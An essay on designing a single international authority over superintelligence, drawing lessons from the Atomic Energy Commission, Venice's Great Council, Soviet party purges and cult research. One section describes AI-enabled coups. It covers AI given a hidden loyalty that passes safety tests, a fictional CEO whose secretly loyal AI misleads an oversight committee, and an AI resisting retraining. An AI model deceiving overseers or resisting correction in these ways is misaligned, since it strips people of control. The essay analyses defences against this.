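The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is probably the closest parallel to an authority that both develops a dangerous technology and decides whether it is safe. Congress created it in 1946 to run the American nuclear programme, including weapons. The AEC owned the country's fissionable material, and the law made information about atomic energy secret unless the AEC chose to release it. A single congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, supervised it.

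In May 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) proposed opening nuclear power to private companies. Its policy statement, reported in Physics Today, called economically competitive nuclear power "a goal of national importance". Industry had few serious complaints about the AEC, though companies occasionally objected that useful information was classified. In 1954 Congress passed a law making the AEC responsible for both encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from it. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the AEC tried to ensure safety without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry's growth.

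In 1956 these duties came into conflict over Fermi 1, an experimental reactor that a group of companies wanted to build near Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers were not convinced there was enough evidence that it would be safe. The AEC withheld their report from the Joint Committee and the governor of Michigan, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025). The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking while the agency was still reviewing the licence application. The agency then issued a conditional construction permit. Ten years later a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

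Critics saw the problem long before Congress acted. In 1959 *Atomic Power*, an article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, complained that the AEC had a "monopoly of fact-finding" and supported moving radiation safety to another body. During the 1960s more and more people objected to the agency's rules on radiation, reactor safety, the location of power plants and the environment. In 1971 a federal court found that the AEC's reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery" of the law. Around the same time, tests on a small model of a reactor core raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach the core of a real reactor, and some AEC researchers publicly disagreed with the agency's assurances.

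By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to split the agency, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Supporters had a practical reason to agree, because people put little trust in an agency's assurance that reactors are safe if they think it also promotes them. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies took over in January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The NRC regulated civilian nuclear power, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over most of the agency's other work.

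The industry may not have captured the AEC in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one way to define the public interest is by the laws Congress has passed. Congress had told the AEC to promote nuclear power, so when it favoured the industry it was partly following the law. The agency's success also depended on the companies' success, so they had little need to corrupt it. An authority over superintelligence could have the same problem even with no companies involved, if its leaders would be celebrated for releasing a new system but get no recognition for delaying it.

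The split ended this conflict for civilian reactors. NRC officials no longer had a legal duty to make nuclear power succeed, and people could challenge their decisions without also attacking the weapons programme. But after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. The NRC also still depended on the companies it regulated for much of its information.

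The split also did not settle how cautious a regulator should be. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues) traces five decades of attempts to reform the NRC. Many recent critics think the agency became too strict. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to change its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. This restored a little of the duty that Congress had removed 50 years earlier.

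The worst omission was in weapons. Congress had separated promotion from regulation only where the public could see the work. The Department of Energy both ran the weapons factories and supervised most of their safety, still largely in secret. In 1989 FBI agents raided the Rocky Flats factory in Colorado to look for evidence of environmental crimes, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty. Congress's own supervision had also been rather closed. Late in 1974 Congress passed a bill requiring members of the Joint Committee to report each year to both houses, in open session as far as possible, according to the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802 Nuclear Energy Reports* (1974).

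MAGIC would repeat the AEC's original design by building the most powerful systems, judging whether they were safe, and keeping most of the evidence secret. The Intelsat plan has a similar weakness, though its founders would vote on whether to release a model. The technical body in the 2025 draft agreement would avoid this conflict because it would regulate AI without building any. If an authority has to build superintelligence, the AEC's history suggests giving the safety decisions to a separate body from the start. Congress took 18 years after the Fermi 1 dispute to break up the AEC, and was able to do so because the AEC had to obey Congress.

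### How an insider could seize control

Companies that want to capture a regulator have to persuade its officials, but someone who controlled a sufficiently capable AI might not have to persuade anyone. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues argue that someone could seize power this way even in an established democracy.

Coups are difficult because many soldiers and officials have to join in or at least stand aside. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, an order an army of robots might have followed, and the coup collapsed within three days.

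Needing fewer people would also make a plot easier to hide, so replacing people with AI could matter even if the AI was no better at their jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that each conspirator has an independent 1% chance of exposing the plot. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.004% with 1,000 conspirators (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) and about 90% with ten.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. In the simplest, a leader replaces staff with AI that openly obeys that leader. An AI trained only to obey the authority's director would follow illegal orders that human staff could refuse.

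An insider could also give the AI a hidden loyalty to one person. The AI would appear to follow its official rules and would pass its safety tests, but it would serve that person when it mattered. This is most dangerous if the same AI later helps train its successors, because they could inherit the loyalty after everyone who knew about it had left.

Finally, a few people could keep the most powerful abilities for themselves. An official might have sole use of an AI that was extremely good at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, while everyone else got a weaker version. This could work even if the AI had no special loyalty to the official, as long as nobody who might resist could use it.

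All this assumes that the AI does what the plotters want. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report by Davidson and colleagues argued that a human coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power. The plotters would have to trust the AI with a great deal of power and could not easily use other people to control it. This could deter a careful plotter. But people who attempt coups are often overconfident, and the risk to everyone else would be greater.

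### Kastner's fictional coup

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Alex Kastner's October 2025 story for the AI Futures Project, illustrates how a takeover using a hidden loyalty might work. Because it is fiction, it is not evidence that such a takeover would happen.

Kastner assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want, but that nobody can reliably check which goals it has. He admits some tension between these assumptions. He also assumes that one company has a clear lead and that its chief executive wants power.

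In the story, the chief executive of the company OpenBrain expects the government to push him aside. In August 2027 he uses an AI that never refuses his requests to make the company's other systems secretly loyal to him. The government then creates an oversight committee, takes away his special access and makes him one voter among several. This is a great improvement on paper, but the committee relies on an AI that is already working for him. That AI talks the other ambitious members out of seizing power themselves.

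The AI then helps persuade the government to combine all American computing power into one project, supposedly to stay ahead of China. Suspicious rival companies demand to inspect OpenBrain's AI with their own, but their systems are weaker and find nothing. A few years later the president still holds office, but the chief executive makes the real decisions.

In the story, officials create a single authority for sensible reasons, including safety and national security, but this removes the only competitors who might have exposed the plot. The most useful lesson for designers is that an authority can be captured before it exists, if it takes over an AI that somebody has already tampered with.

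A LessWrong reader of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that subtle manipulation would be so effective, and guessed, with low confidence, that it could multiply the odds of success by no more than about ten, for example from one to 1,000 to about one to 100. That is a fair criticism of a plot that depends on speeches and social media. It would be much less reassuring if the AI also controlled weapons, as it does later in the story.

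### Defences against a body with no rival

The AI Futures Project thinks that a sufficiently concerned government could prevent insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. That is encouraging if a government has power over the developer, but a single authority might have nobody above it, so each defence would have to work without outside enforcement.

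Davidson and colleagues want developers to adopt rules against helping with a coup and train their AI to follow them. If the rules are public, people can object to a clause that gives the director final authority. The rules should also cover the versions of the AI that staff use internally, since Kastner's chief executive needs an AI without restrictions.

Publishing the rules doesn't prove that the AI follows them. The authority could publish one document and train its AI on another, or change the rules once it felt secure. Its founders could try to prevent this by training the AI to resist any secret change to its rules. But an AI that resists retraining might also resist when people try to correct an honest mistake in it. As a compromise, the AI could accept a change only if several independent parties had approved it, but the rules would then depend on the next defence.

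One defence against capture is to divide control over access, so that no one can retrain the AI, switch off its monitoring or use its most dangerous abilities alone. The AI Futures Project's ideal is many independent layers of security, so that no one person or AI understands the whole system. This can work inside a monopoly as long as the overseers have different interests, which doesn't require separate companies. A Chinese official and an American official, for example, might watch each other more closely than two competing companies would.

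But the overseers need separate advice as well as separate votes. If they all ask the same AI whether a request is suspicious, that AI could mislead them all if it had a hidden loyalty, as it does in Kastner's story. They also need the power to act on what they find, and shared kill switches might not be enough once the AI controls the army.

Outside audits suffer most from the lack of a rival, because human experts might be unable to detect a hidden loyalty in a superintelligence without comparable AI of their own. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised supplier could not control everything, but a monopoly on development would leave only one supplier.

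The authority could recover some of the benefit by having two or three teams train separate systems from scratch, with different staff and computers, and using each system to inspect the others. This would be expensive, and one director could still corrupt all the teams, so members would have to appoint the team leaders separately. Auditors could also start work before the authority had superintelligence and record how it trained each system, because it is much easier to watch people build an AI than to discover afterwards what they did to it.

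The simplest defence may be to keep some jobs for people. If human soldiers guarded the data centres and human engineers had to approve each major change, a plotter would again need many accomplices. The authority would act more slowly as a result, and its leaders would face pressure to automate the jobs whenever a human made a serious mistake. The jobs would protect outsiders only if the people in them were willing to refuse orders.

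## Why ruling groups shrink and close their ranks

Many of the defences against capture depend on several people sharing control. Shared control may not last, even if no company bribes anyone and nobody plots a coup. A ruling group can shrink as some members push out others, or it can close itself to outsiders. Either can happen without the other, and a closed group can grow.

### Michels's iron law of oligarchy

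The best-known theory of why this happens comes from the sociologist Robert Michels. In *Political Parties* (1911), he studied European socialist parties and trade unions, above all the German Social Democratic Party, to which he had belonged. He chose them because they were unusually committed to democracy, and he reasoned that if a few leaders controlled even these organisations, a few would control any organisation. He summed this up as "Who says organization, says oligarchy" and called it the iron law of oligarchy (rule by a few).

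He argues that hundreds of thousands of members can't meet to discuss every decision, so they elect delegates and hire officials. The officials learn how to run a budget, negotiate and speak in public, while most members are busy with their jobs and rarely come to meetings. Officials also edit the party newspaper and set the agenda. After some years the members can't easily do without these officials, and a leader can often win an argument by threatening to resign.

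The leaders' interests change too. A metalworker who has become a salaried official doesn't want to go back to the factory. He avoids risks that might destroy the organisation, even if its original goals require them. He also helps decide whom to promote, so ambitious younger members have to please him. This can happen without bad intentions, and many members are grateful that somebody else does the work.

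Michels supported the argument with many examples but didn't count how often organisations escaped the pattern. He also tended to confuse two meanings of oligarchy. Leaders of a large organisation almost always have more influence than ordinary members, but it doesn't follow that the members can't remove them. The claim that members can't remove their leaders matters more for an authority over superintelligence, and the evidence for it is weaker.

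Advanced AI could strengthen or weaken this process, depending on who can use it. If only the leaders could use the best AI, they would have a far greater advantage in expertise than any party official had in 1911. If every member had an equally good AI adviser, a delegate with no staff could check the budget and draft an alternative in an afternoon.

### The printers' union

The most famous exception is the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in the United States and Canada. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it in *Union Democracy* (1956).

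Most American unions at the time had one dominant group of leaders, who seldom lost an election. The printers' union had two permanent parties, which put up rival candidates for the top offices and criticised each other openly. Challengers repeatedly defeated sitting presidents, who then left office. Members also voted directly on many union policies.

Lipset and his colleagues explained this largely by features of the printing trade that interrupted the steps Michels had described. Printers earned good wages, so a defeated union officer could return to the shop without losing much income or status. They were literate, and because many worked nights, they spent their free time with one another. They formed clubs, sports teams and benevolent societies, where members practised running organisations and heard union news that the leaders didn't control.

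It also helped that strong local unions had existed before the national one and kept much of their independence, because an opposition leader could build support in one city before running for national office. Once there were two parties, members came to see opposition as normal rather than disloyal.

This case refutes an iron law of oligarchy, but organizations may still tend strongly toward it. Lipset and his colleagues chose the union because it was unusual, and they doubted that many others could meet the same conditions. Its democracy also depended on a trade that computers later largely eliminated. The union merged into the much larger Communications Workers of America in 1987.

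An authority over superintelligence would lack most of these advantages unless its founders provided them. A commissioner who went from helping to run the world to being a private citizen would lose much more status than a union president who returned to the print shop. In a secret laboratory like MAGIC, staff could hardly discuss the leadership with friends outside. The founders could guarantee former officials a good income and let rival groups of candidates campaign, but a habit of tolerating opposition would be harder to create.

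### When members expel one another

Michels explains how leaders escape the control of ordinary members, but not why leaders turn on one another. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model that conflict mathematically in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008).

Each member of a ruling group has a fixed amount of power, which might represent soldiers or weapons. Any subgroup with more than half of the total power can expel everyone else. The remaining members divide the benefits of ruling in proportion to their power, so each wants the group to be as small as possible, provided they stay in it.

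After an expulsion, the survivors face the same rule, under which any subgroup with more than half of the remaining power can expel the others. Nobody can make a binding promise to stop expelling people, so members think ahead and refuse to join a plot if they would be expelled next. A group is stable if it contains no smaller group that holds more than half the power and would itself be stable.

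The smallest groups are easy to work out if their members are nearly equal in strength. One person ruling alone is stable because nobody is left to expel him. A group of two is unstable because one member will be slightly stronger and can expel the other. A group of three is stable. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because his stronger partner could then expel him.

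In a group of four, any three members hold about 75% of the power and would form a stable group, so three of them expel the fourth. The same reasoning applies to groups of other sizes.

| Nearly equal members | Stable subgroup with over half the power | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | None | Stable |
| **2** | The slightly stronger member | Falls to 1 |
| **3** | None; pairs are unstable | Stable |
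| **4 to 6** | Three members | Falls to 3 |
| **7** | None; three members have only about 43% | Stable |
| **8 to 14** | Seven members | Falls to 7 |
| **15** | None; seven members have only about 47% | Stable |

If a group of *k* members is stable, the next stable size is 2*k* + 1, the smallest group in which *k* members make up less than half. This gives stable sizes of 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, as in the paper.

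A group of nine nearly equal members therefore shrinks to seven. Five of them would have 56% of the power, enough to expel the other four, but would then shrink to three. The two who would lose their places refuse to join, and the other three are too weak to act without them. A group of six would have the same problem. Seven have 78% of the power and can trust one another, because no stable subgroup has a majority of their combined power.

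Power is only nearly equal in this example because Acemoglu and his colleagues rule out exact ties. If it were exactly equal, neither member of a pair could expel the other, so the stable sizes would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a group of nine would shrink to eight.

The United States would have 52% of the votes in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI". A member with 52% of the power can rule alone, because the others have only 48% between them and can't form a majority without that member.

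Being the strongest member of a group can be dangerous for someone with less than half of the total power. In the paper's example, four people have 3, 4, 5 and 10 units of power. The first three have 12 of the 22 units, so together they can expel the strongest person. Any two of them could then beat the third, but all three are safe because the remaining two would not trust each other afterwards. None of them would prefer a three-person alliance with the strongest person, who could then expel both partners.

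Requiring two thirds of the power for an expulsion doesn't always protect members. Three nearly equal members are stable under majority rule, but under a two-thirds rule the two strongest can safely expel the third, because neither could then expel the other. In another group, a member with 52% of the power would need partners to expel anyone, but partners with only 15% between them would be foolish to help. Once the rest had gone, the strongest member would have 52 of the remaining 67 points, or 78%, and could expel the partners too. The partners would be safe only if they had at least 26 points between them.

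This table is a poor guide to how large a real committee should be. In the model, a group of 15 nearly equal commissioners would be stable, but if one died, seven of the remaining 14 would expel the other seven. Real people don't know one another's power as precisely as the model assumes, and many would hesitate to expel a colleague even if they would gain from it.

The model also leaves out law. If a court could reinstate an expelled member and the army obeyed the court, the first expulsion might never happen. Any other promise that members could enforce might have the same effect. Acemoglu and his colleagues exclude such promises because they want to explain regimes in which institutions can't guarantee anyone's position. An authority over superintelligence would begin with a treaty or constitution, so the model would apply only once the authority's members could safely ignore that document.

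It also leaves out reasons to keep members. A ruling group may need their skills, or need to stay large enough to resist everyone outside it. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys later research on threats from palace coups and mass protests, and on the common choice to give loyal people jobs that require competence. Superintelligence could remove some of these reasons to keep members, because leaders with AI experts and robot soldiers would lose little by expelling a colleague.

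### Venice closes its Great Council

Medieval Venice first became more open, then closed. Puga and Trefler (2014) argue in *International Trade and Institutional Change* that trade caused both changes. In the city's early centuries, a few families largely controlled the office of doge, its ruler. As trade in the eastern Mediterranean grew, merchants became rich enough to demand a share of power. In 1032 they ended the doge's practice of choosing his successor, and in 1172, after a crowd killed a doge, they established a parliament called the Great Council.

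In medieval Venice, a contract called the colleganza helped poorer people join the ruling merchants. An investor supplied the goods or money for a voyage and usually took three quarters of the profit, while a travelling merchant did the work and kept the rest. If the ship sank, the investor bore the loss. In 1199 Zaccaria Stagnario, the grandson of a freed slave, sailed to Constantinople with 300 pounds of another man's money. By 1207 he held public office there and was investing in other people's voyages.

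To measure this mobility, Puga and Trefler collected 8,178 names from the surviving lists of council members between 1261 and 1296, and standardised the surnames to track families over time. Of the 162 families with seats in the 1260s, 47 had none in the mid-1290s, while 50 new families held 13% of the seats. Most of the newcomers were merchants, and some of the oldest families were in decline.

The established families tried to stop this. Four motions to restrict membership failed between 1286 and 1296, but one passed on 28 February 1297. It let anyone who had sat in the council in the previous four years return with 12 votes from the Council of Forty, a smaller body that the older families controlled. Other candidates faced much greater obstacles. After further laws, by 1323 a man could sit in the council only if his father and grandfather had done so.

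However, the council grew as it closed, from an average of about 415 members before 1297 to about 950 by 1323. Its leaders admitted many families who might otherwise have led a revolt. Of the 257 families in the council in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the closure.

Puga and Trefler explain this with a model. Suppose each council member is worth three outsiders in a fight, because the council controls the state's forces. At first, members make up 5% of the population, and middling merchants who hope to join make up another 50%. If the council closes to new members, the merchants revolt and win, because 3 × 5 is less than 50. As trade enriches more people, the members' share grows to 15% and the hopeful merchants' share falls to 40%. The council can then close, because 3 × 15 is more than 40.

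But members also want to keep outsiders out of the best trade. That would anger all of the other 85%, who would win. If the council first admits enough people to make up 25% of the population, it can match the remaining 75% and impose the restriction. If a member is worth *k* outsiders, the council needs a share of at least 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). These percentages are invented, and Puga and Trefler designed the model to fit Venice, so its fit isn't independent evidence. The model does show how the same growth in wealth could first open politics and then close it.

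Some Venetians resisted. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and 11 associates forced their way into the council chamber, and the authorities executed them that night. An armed revolt in June 1310 failed partly because a storm disrupted the rebels' communications. Within a month the nobles set up the Council of Ten to hunt down the rebels' supporters, and it soon became a permanent security service with its own police. Historians disagree about whether the 1310 rebels were mainly opposing the closure or pursuing personal and family quarrels.

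The nobles then closed the most profitable trade. From the 1320s the state owned the merchant galleys and let only nobles bid to operate them, and a law of 1324 barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth. Puga and Trefler read 2,833 commercial documents to see whether these rules excluded commoners, and found 381 colleganza contracts from 1073 to 1342. Commoners took part in 27% of those from 1310 to 1323, but only one of the 34 from 1324 onwards.

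That comparison probably exaggerates the change, because one notary wrote all 34 of the later contracts, and fewer of his customers were commoners to begin with. Of his 44 contracts from 1317 to 1323, seven (16%) involved a commoner. If nothing had changed, a fall from seven in 44 to one in 34 would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The laws on galleys are stronger evidence of exclusion, since they openly reserved the auctions for nobles.

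Most nobles didn't share in the gains for long. Puga and Trefler traced 6,959 noble marriages from 1400 to 1599 and found that the families best connected by marriage also dominated the galley trade. None of the families admitted during the closure became important in this network. Between 1495 and 1529, 30 people from 17 families owned 38% of the galley shares.

The poorer nobles still had votes, and they used them to make the nobility more exclusive. They wanted government jobs, which the richest families kept giving to clients and illegitimate sons. In 1367 the poorer nobles won a law requiring the Great Council to approve appointments, and the council passed another excluding illegitimate sons from the nobility. The pressure to exclude outsiders therefore came partly from the weakest insiders, who had the most to lose from competition.

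### The Soviet Communist Party

The Soviet Communist Party banned organised opposition within its ranks before it had a dictator. In March 1921, during an uprising by sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, the party's Tenth Congress passed *On Party Unity* (1921), a resolution that dissolved every group within the party that had its own programme and threatened members who disobeyed with immediate expulsion. Individuals could still criticise the leadership, and the resolution promised regular pamphlets for debate. But critics who may not organise have little chance of winning a vote, so the ban outlawed the kind of organised opposition that had kept the printers' union democratic.

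The resolution also let the Central Committee, the party's governing body between congresses, expel its own members by a two-thirds vote at a special meeting. At first the two-thirds requirement protected members. In August 1921 the leadership tried to expel Alexander Shliapnikov, who had led a group called the Workers' Opposition, but fell one vote short, according to *On Certain Members of the Former Workers' Opposition* (1922).

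Control of appointments was at least as important as the ban. During the civil war the party was short of capable people, so the centre sent officials wherever they were needed. Party rules required local members to elect their secretary. In practice, as *Rebuilding the Soviet nomenklatura 1945-1948* (Lewin, 2003) describes, the centre would send a candidate and the members would promptly elect him. This practice continued after the emergency ended. According to Boldovskii (2024), Lenin told the 1922 congress that the Central Committee could not direct policy without the right to assign people.

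Pravda's *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* (1922) reported that in April 1922 the Central Committee confirmed Stalin as general secretary, with Molotov and Kuibyshev as the other secretaries. The department that assigned officials filled 10,351 posts that year and 12,227 between May and December 1923. By 1926 the central lists covered 1,535 of the most important posts, including 894 that were supposed to be filled by election.

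In October 1923, the *Declaration of the 46*, signed by party insiders (Preobrazhensky, Breslav, Serebriakov and colleagues, 1923), warned the party's top leaders that members were afraid to criticise decisions even in private. The signatories also complained that party secretaries increasingly chose the delegates to the congresses that were supposed to choose the leadership. The historian Robert Daniels later called this a "circular flow of power", in which the centre appointed the secretaries, the secretaries picked the delegates, and the delegates elected the centre.

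Some of the signatories admitted that they had chosen not to resist a dictatorship within the party after 1921. They had accepted it as a temporary measure and now thought it had outlived its purpose. At least 26 of the 46 died between 1936 and 1938, most of them by execution.

The top leadership shrank too. After Lenin's death in 1924, the Politburo, its inner committee, had seven full members. Stalin first sided with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky. He then sided with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and later turned on those three. He was the only one of the seven still in the Politburo by the end of 1930, and the only one still alive by the end of 1940.

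This resembles the coalition model but doesn't fit it well. Under the model, a group of seven nearly equal members should have been stable. Members should also have foreseen that they would be next, yet Stalin found new partners each time. This was probably mainly because power wasn't fixed. Whenever someone lost a post, Stalin could help choose the replacement, so each victory made him stronger in the next contest. His colleagues seem to have underestimated this until it was too late.

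The party's open opposition was already tiny by 1927, when it received about 4,000 votes against 724,000 for the official line, according to Khrushchev (1956), in *Khrushchev's Secret Speech, 'On the Cult of Personality and Its Consequences'*. The vote shows that few members were willing to oppose the leadership openly, but it is poor evidence of what they believed, because they had good reason to hide their opinions.

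Loyal party members were not safe either. Khrushchev said that of the 1,966 delegates to the party's Seventeenth Congress in 1934, the authorities later arrested 1,108 (56%) for supposed counter-revolutionary crimes, though he didn't say how many of them died. The congress had elected 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee, and he said that 98 of them (70%) were "arrested and shot", mostly in 1937 and 1938. He also said the Central Committee had never properly considered its members' expulsions, so the rule that had saved Shliapnikov by one vote no longer protected anyone.

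Khrushchev had a reason to put all the blame on Stalin, because he had joined the Central Committee in 1934 and led the Moscow party during the purges. He praised the collective leadership of Lenin's time and said that Stalin had stopped respecting the party mainly after 1934. The documents of 1921 and 1923 point to an earlier start, when many of the later victims helped build the system or chose to tolerate it.

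Stalin's successors had the security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, shot in 1953, but after that they mostly stopped killing one another. In 1957 Khrushchev defeated a majority of the party's inner committee by appealing to the full Central Committee, and he sent the losers to minor jobs. When his colleagues removed him in 1964, they gave him a pension. No court could have enforced this restraint, so rulers can sometimes make expulsion less dangerous even without binding promises, which the model leaves out.

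### How much two failures can show

In both cases a small body gained control over who could join a larger one, the Council of Forty in Venice and the Secretariat and its personnel department in the Soviet party. Both changes came in steps, through official decisions, and some of the most important steps followed a revolt. The larger bodies grew even as fewer people held real power, so counting seats would have been a poor way to detect either closure. The Great Council more than doubled, and the Soviet Central Committee went from about 40 full and candidate members in 1921 to 139 in 1934.

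Venetian nobles could pass their seats to their sons, so they had a secure position to defend, and even the poorest kept a vote. The doge remained an elected official with limited powers. Soviet leaders, by contrast, were appointed and could be removed. Venice became a hereditary oligarchy that lasted until 1797, while the Soviet party came under one man's control within about a decade. Venice mainly restricted membership, but the Soviet leaders also tried to exclude rival opinions.

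Both cases are famous because the ruling group closed, so they are weak evidence of how often ruling groups do. Someone could find two such examples whether 5% or 95% of ruling groups eventually close. To estimate the rate, a researcher would have to list many ruling bodies without knowing what became of them, then count how many closed.

Other ruling groups are well known for sharing power more widely. Britain's parliament, controlled by wealthy men, gradually extended the vote between 1832 and 1928. Puga and Trefler cite research finding that Atlantic trade strengthened England's merchants and helped them limit the crown's power. Trade had done the same in Venice before 1297, so growing wealth doesn't always lead a ruling group to close its ranks.

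The two cases are better evidence about how closure works than about how likely it is. They suggest that control over admission and appointments matters even if the founders have divided the votes fairly. Under the 2025 draft agreement, any country that joined the United States and China on the Executive Council would gain a veto, so the two would have little reason to admit a country unless it was strong enough to threaten them. The MAGIC proposal doesn't specify who would choose MAGIC's leaders. If the director chose the staff and the staff advised members on whom to appoint as the next director, MAGIC could have a circular flow of power from its first day.

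## How a group with a mission to save humanity becomes cult-like

The nobles of Venice and the leaders of the Soviet party closed their ranks to outsiders largely to protect their own positions. A group can also do this because its members sincerely believe that they are saving the world and that outsiders would get in the way. The staff of an authority over superintelligence might well believe this, and they might even be right about the danger.

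### What makes a group cult-like

Most scholars of new religions avoid the word "cult". Sociologists once used it as a technical term, but in ordinary speech it has become an insult, according to *When is a Group a Cult?* by Inform, a British charity that provides information about minority religions. Inform prefers not to apply the word to any particular group.

In *Brainwashing*, Introvigne argues that the common accusation that cults brainwash their members is circular. People decide that a group uses brainwashing because they can't imagine anyone freely accepting its beliefs, then call it a cult because it uses brainwashing. The evidence for irresistible persuasion is also poor. The sociologist Eileen Barker found that very few potential recruits joined the Unification Church, even though its members (the "Moonies") were notorious for showering newcomers with affection. Introvigne would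 rather prosecute groups for real crimes, such as violence and sexual abuse, which also happen in old and respectable churches.

Someone who finds the idea of AI causing human extinction absurd could call any group that worries about it a cult. It is fairer to ignore what a group believes and ask whether it tolerates doubt, how much it demands of its members and how hard it is to leave, all of which outsiders can observe.

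In *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool* (2004), the sociologist Janja Lalich describes four parts of a cult: a leader with a strong emotional hold on followers, a belief system that explains everything and offers a path to salvation, explicit rules, and pressure from other members. Together they can form a "self-sealing system", in which members treat even contrary evidence as support for the doctrine. Committed members still make choices, but they can no longer imagine life outside the group. Lalich calls this "bounded choice". The beliefs need not be religious. In *Cults Today*, she places groups on a continuum from harmless to dangerous.

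The most widely used checklist comes from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed people who had gone through the Chinese Communist programme of "thought reform". In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he proposed eight criteria for judging any group. The signs in the last column are invented.

| Lifton's criterion | What it means | Possible sign in an AI laboratory |
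|---|---|---|
| **Milieu control** | The group controls what members hear and whom they talk to | Staff need permission to see old friends |
| **Mystical manipulation** | Leaders stage events that seem spontaneous, for a higher purpose | Managers secretly organise a "spontaneous" show of support for the director |
| **Demand for purity** | Everything is either good or evil | Colleagues treat a small doubt as betrayal |
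| **Cult of confession** | Members must reveal their private faults and thoughts | Staff confess their doubts at weekly meetings |
| **Sacred science** | The doctrine is both sacred and scientifically certain | Nobody may publish a risk estimate that differs from the founder's |
| **Loading the language** | Stock phrases end arguments | Staff answer every objection with the same slogan |
| **Doctrine over person** | The doctrine outweighs a member's own experience | A tester who finds a system harmless assumes she made a mistake |
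| **Dispensing of existence** | Only believers fully count as people | Staff talk about outsiders as if their lives didn't matter |

Ordinary organisations show some of these signs too. Lifton says that every group has some loaded language, so one or two mild signs are weak evidence. Many of the people he interviewed had been prisoners, and a scientist who can resign is in a very different position.

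### Selection and secrecy

A group that wants to save humanity attracts people who already agree with it. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 qualified engineers think superintelligence will kill everyone unless a single laboratory controls it. If 20% of those engineers apply to work there, and only 0.2% of the others do, the laboratory gets 200 applications from believers and 198 from everyone else. Even before the laboratory tries to persuade anyone, about half its applicants hold an opinion that only 1% of qualified engineers share.

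Secrecy keeps the staff from hearing what the other engineers think and gives them a reason to dismiss outside critics, who don't know the secrets. Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger about this in 1968, shortly before Kissinger became national security adviser. Ellsberg said officials with secret information soon find it hard to learn from anyone who lacks it, because they keep wondering what that person would say if he knew what they know.

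Secrecy can also hide members' doubts from one another. If ten people in separate teams each suspect that the director is wrong but can't discuss it, each may conclude that nobody else has noticed a problem.

### Why costly demands can strengthen a group

The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that heavy demands can make a group stronger, even if its members are perfectly rational. *Sacrifice and Stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) treats religion as a "club good", something members produce together and enjoy more when others take part enthusiastically. Such groups attract free riders, who enjoy the benefits but contribute little. Rules that require strange clothes or strict diets, or ban outside entertainment, discourage free riders by making life outside the group less rewarding. The model also covers communes, political parties and work groups.

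Suppose four members of a group have $10 each. They can keep it or put it into a common fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each ends up with $20. But a member who keeps the $10 while the others contribute ends up with $25, so everyone is tempted to keep the money.

If the group destroys 45 cents of every dollar a member keeps, the cheat gets only $20.50, and the gain from cheating falls from $5 to 50 cents. Full contributors lose nothing, because they keep nothing. The seemingly wasteful rule costs money only for people who planned to hold some back, which gives them a reason to join another group.

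Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues tested this idea in a laboratory in *Cooperation through unproductive costs* (2013). Participants chose between groups that destroyed different shares of the money members kept rather than contributed, up to 45 cents per dollar. More than half of the people the researchers classified as cooperators chose to make such a sacrifice, and most of the others refused. Members contributed about 85% of their money in the groups that destroyed the most, 35% in the middle groups and 15% in the groups that destroyed the least. The experiment had no leader or ideology, so demanding sacrifices can increase cooperation without either.

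Evidence from real communes only partly supports the theory. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) compares the demands that 83 American communes made of their members in the nineteenth century, such as giving up alcohol or tobacco, following a dress code and limiting contact with outsiders. Religious communes made more than twice as many demands as secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but secular communes that demanded more did not. In an earlier study of 200 communes, Sosis found that 39% of the religious ones were still going after 20 years, compared with 6% of the secular ones.

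These data don't prove that sacrifice kept the religious communes together, since a commune with devoted members can also ask more of them. One explanation for the difference between the two kinds of commune is that people resent a costly rule if they judge it by its practical benefits, and accept it more easily if they consider it sacred. In that case, a secular authority that asks for enormous sacrifices may hold together better when its staff treat the mission as sacred, which would give its leaders a reason to encourage this.

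Demands that screen out lazy people can also screen out sceptics. A researcher who is 60% sure that the mission is necessary may be willing to work hard for it but not to give up her friends and her career. If the group demands that sacrifice, it would lose someone who could help find its mistakes.

### Losing outside ties, then losing the moderates

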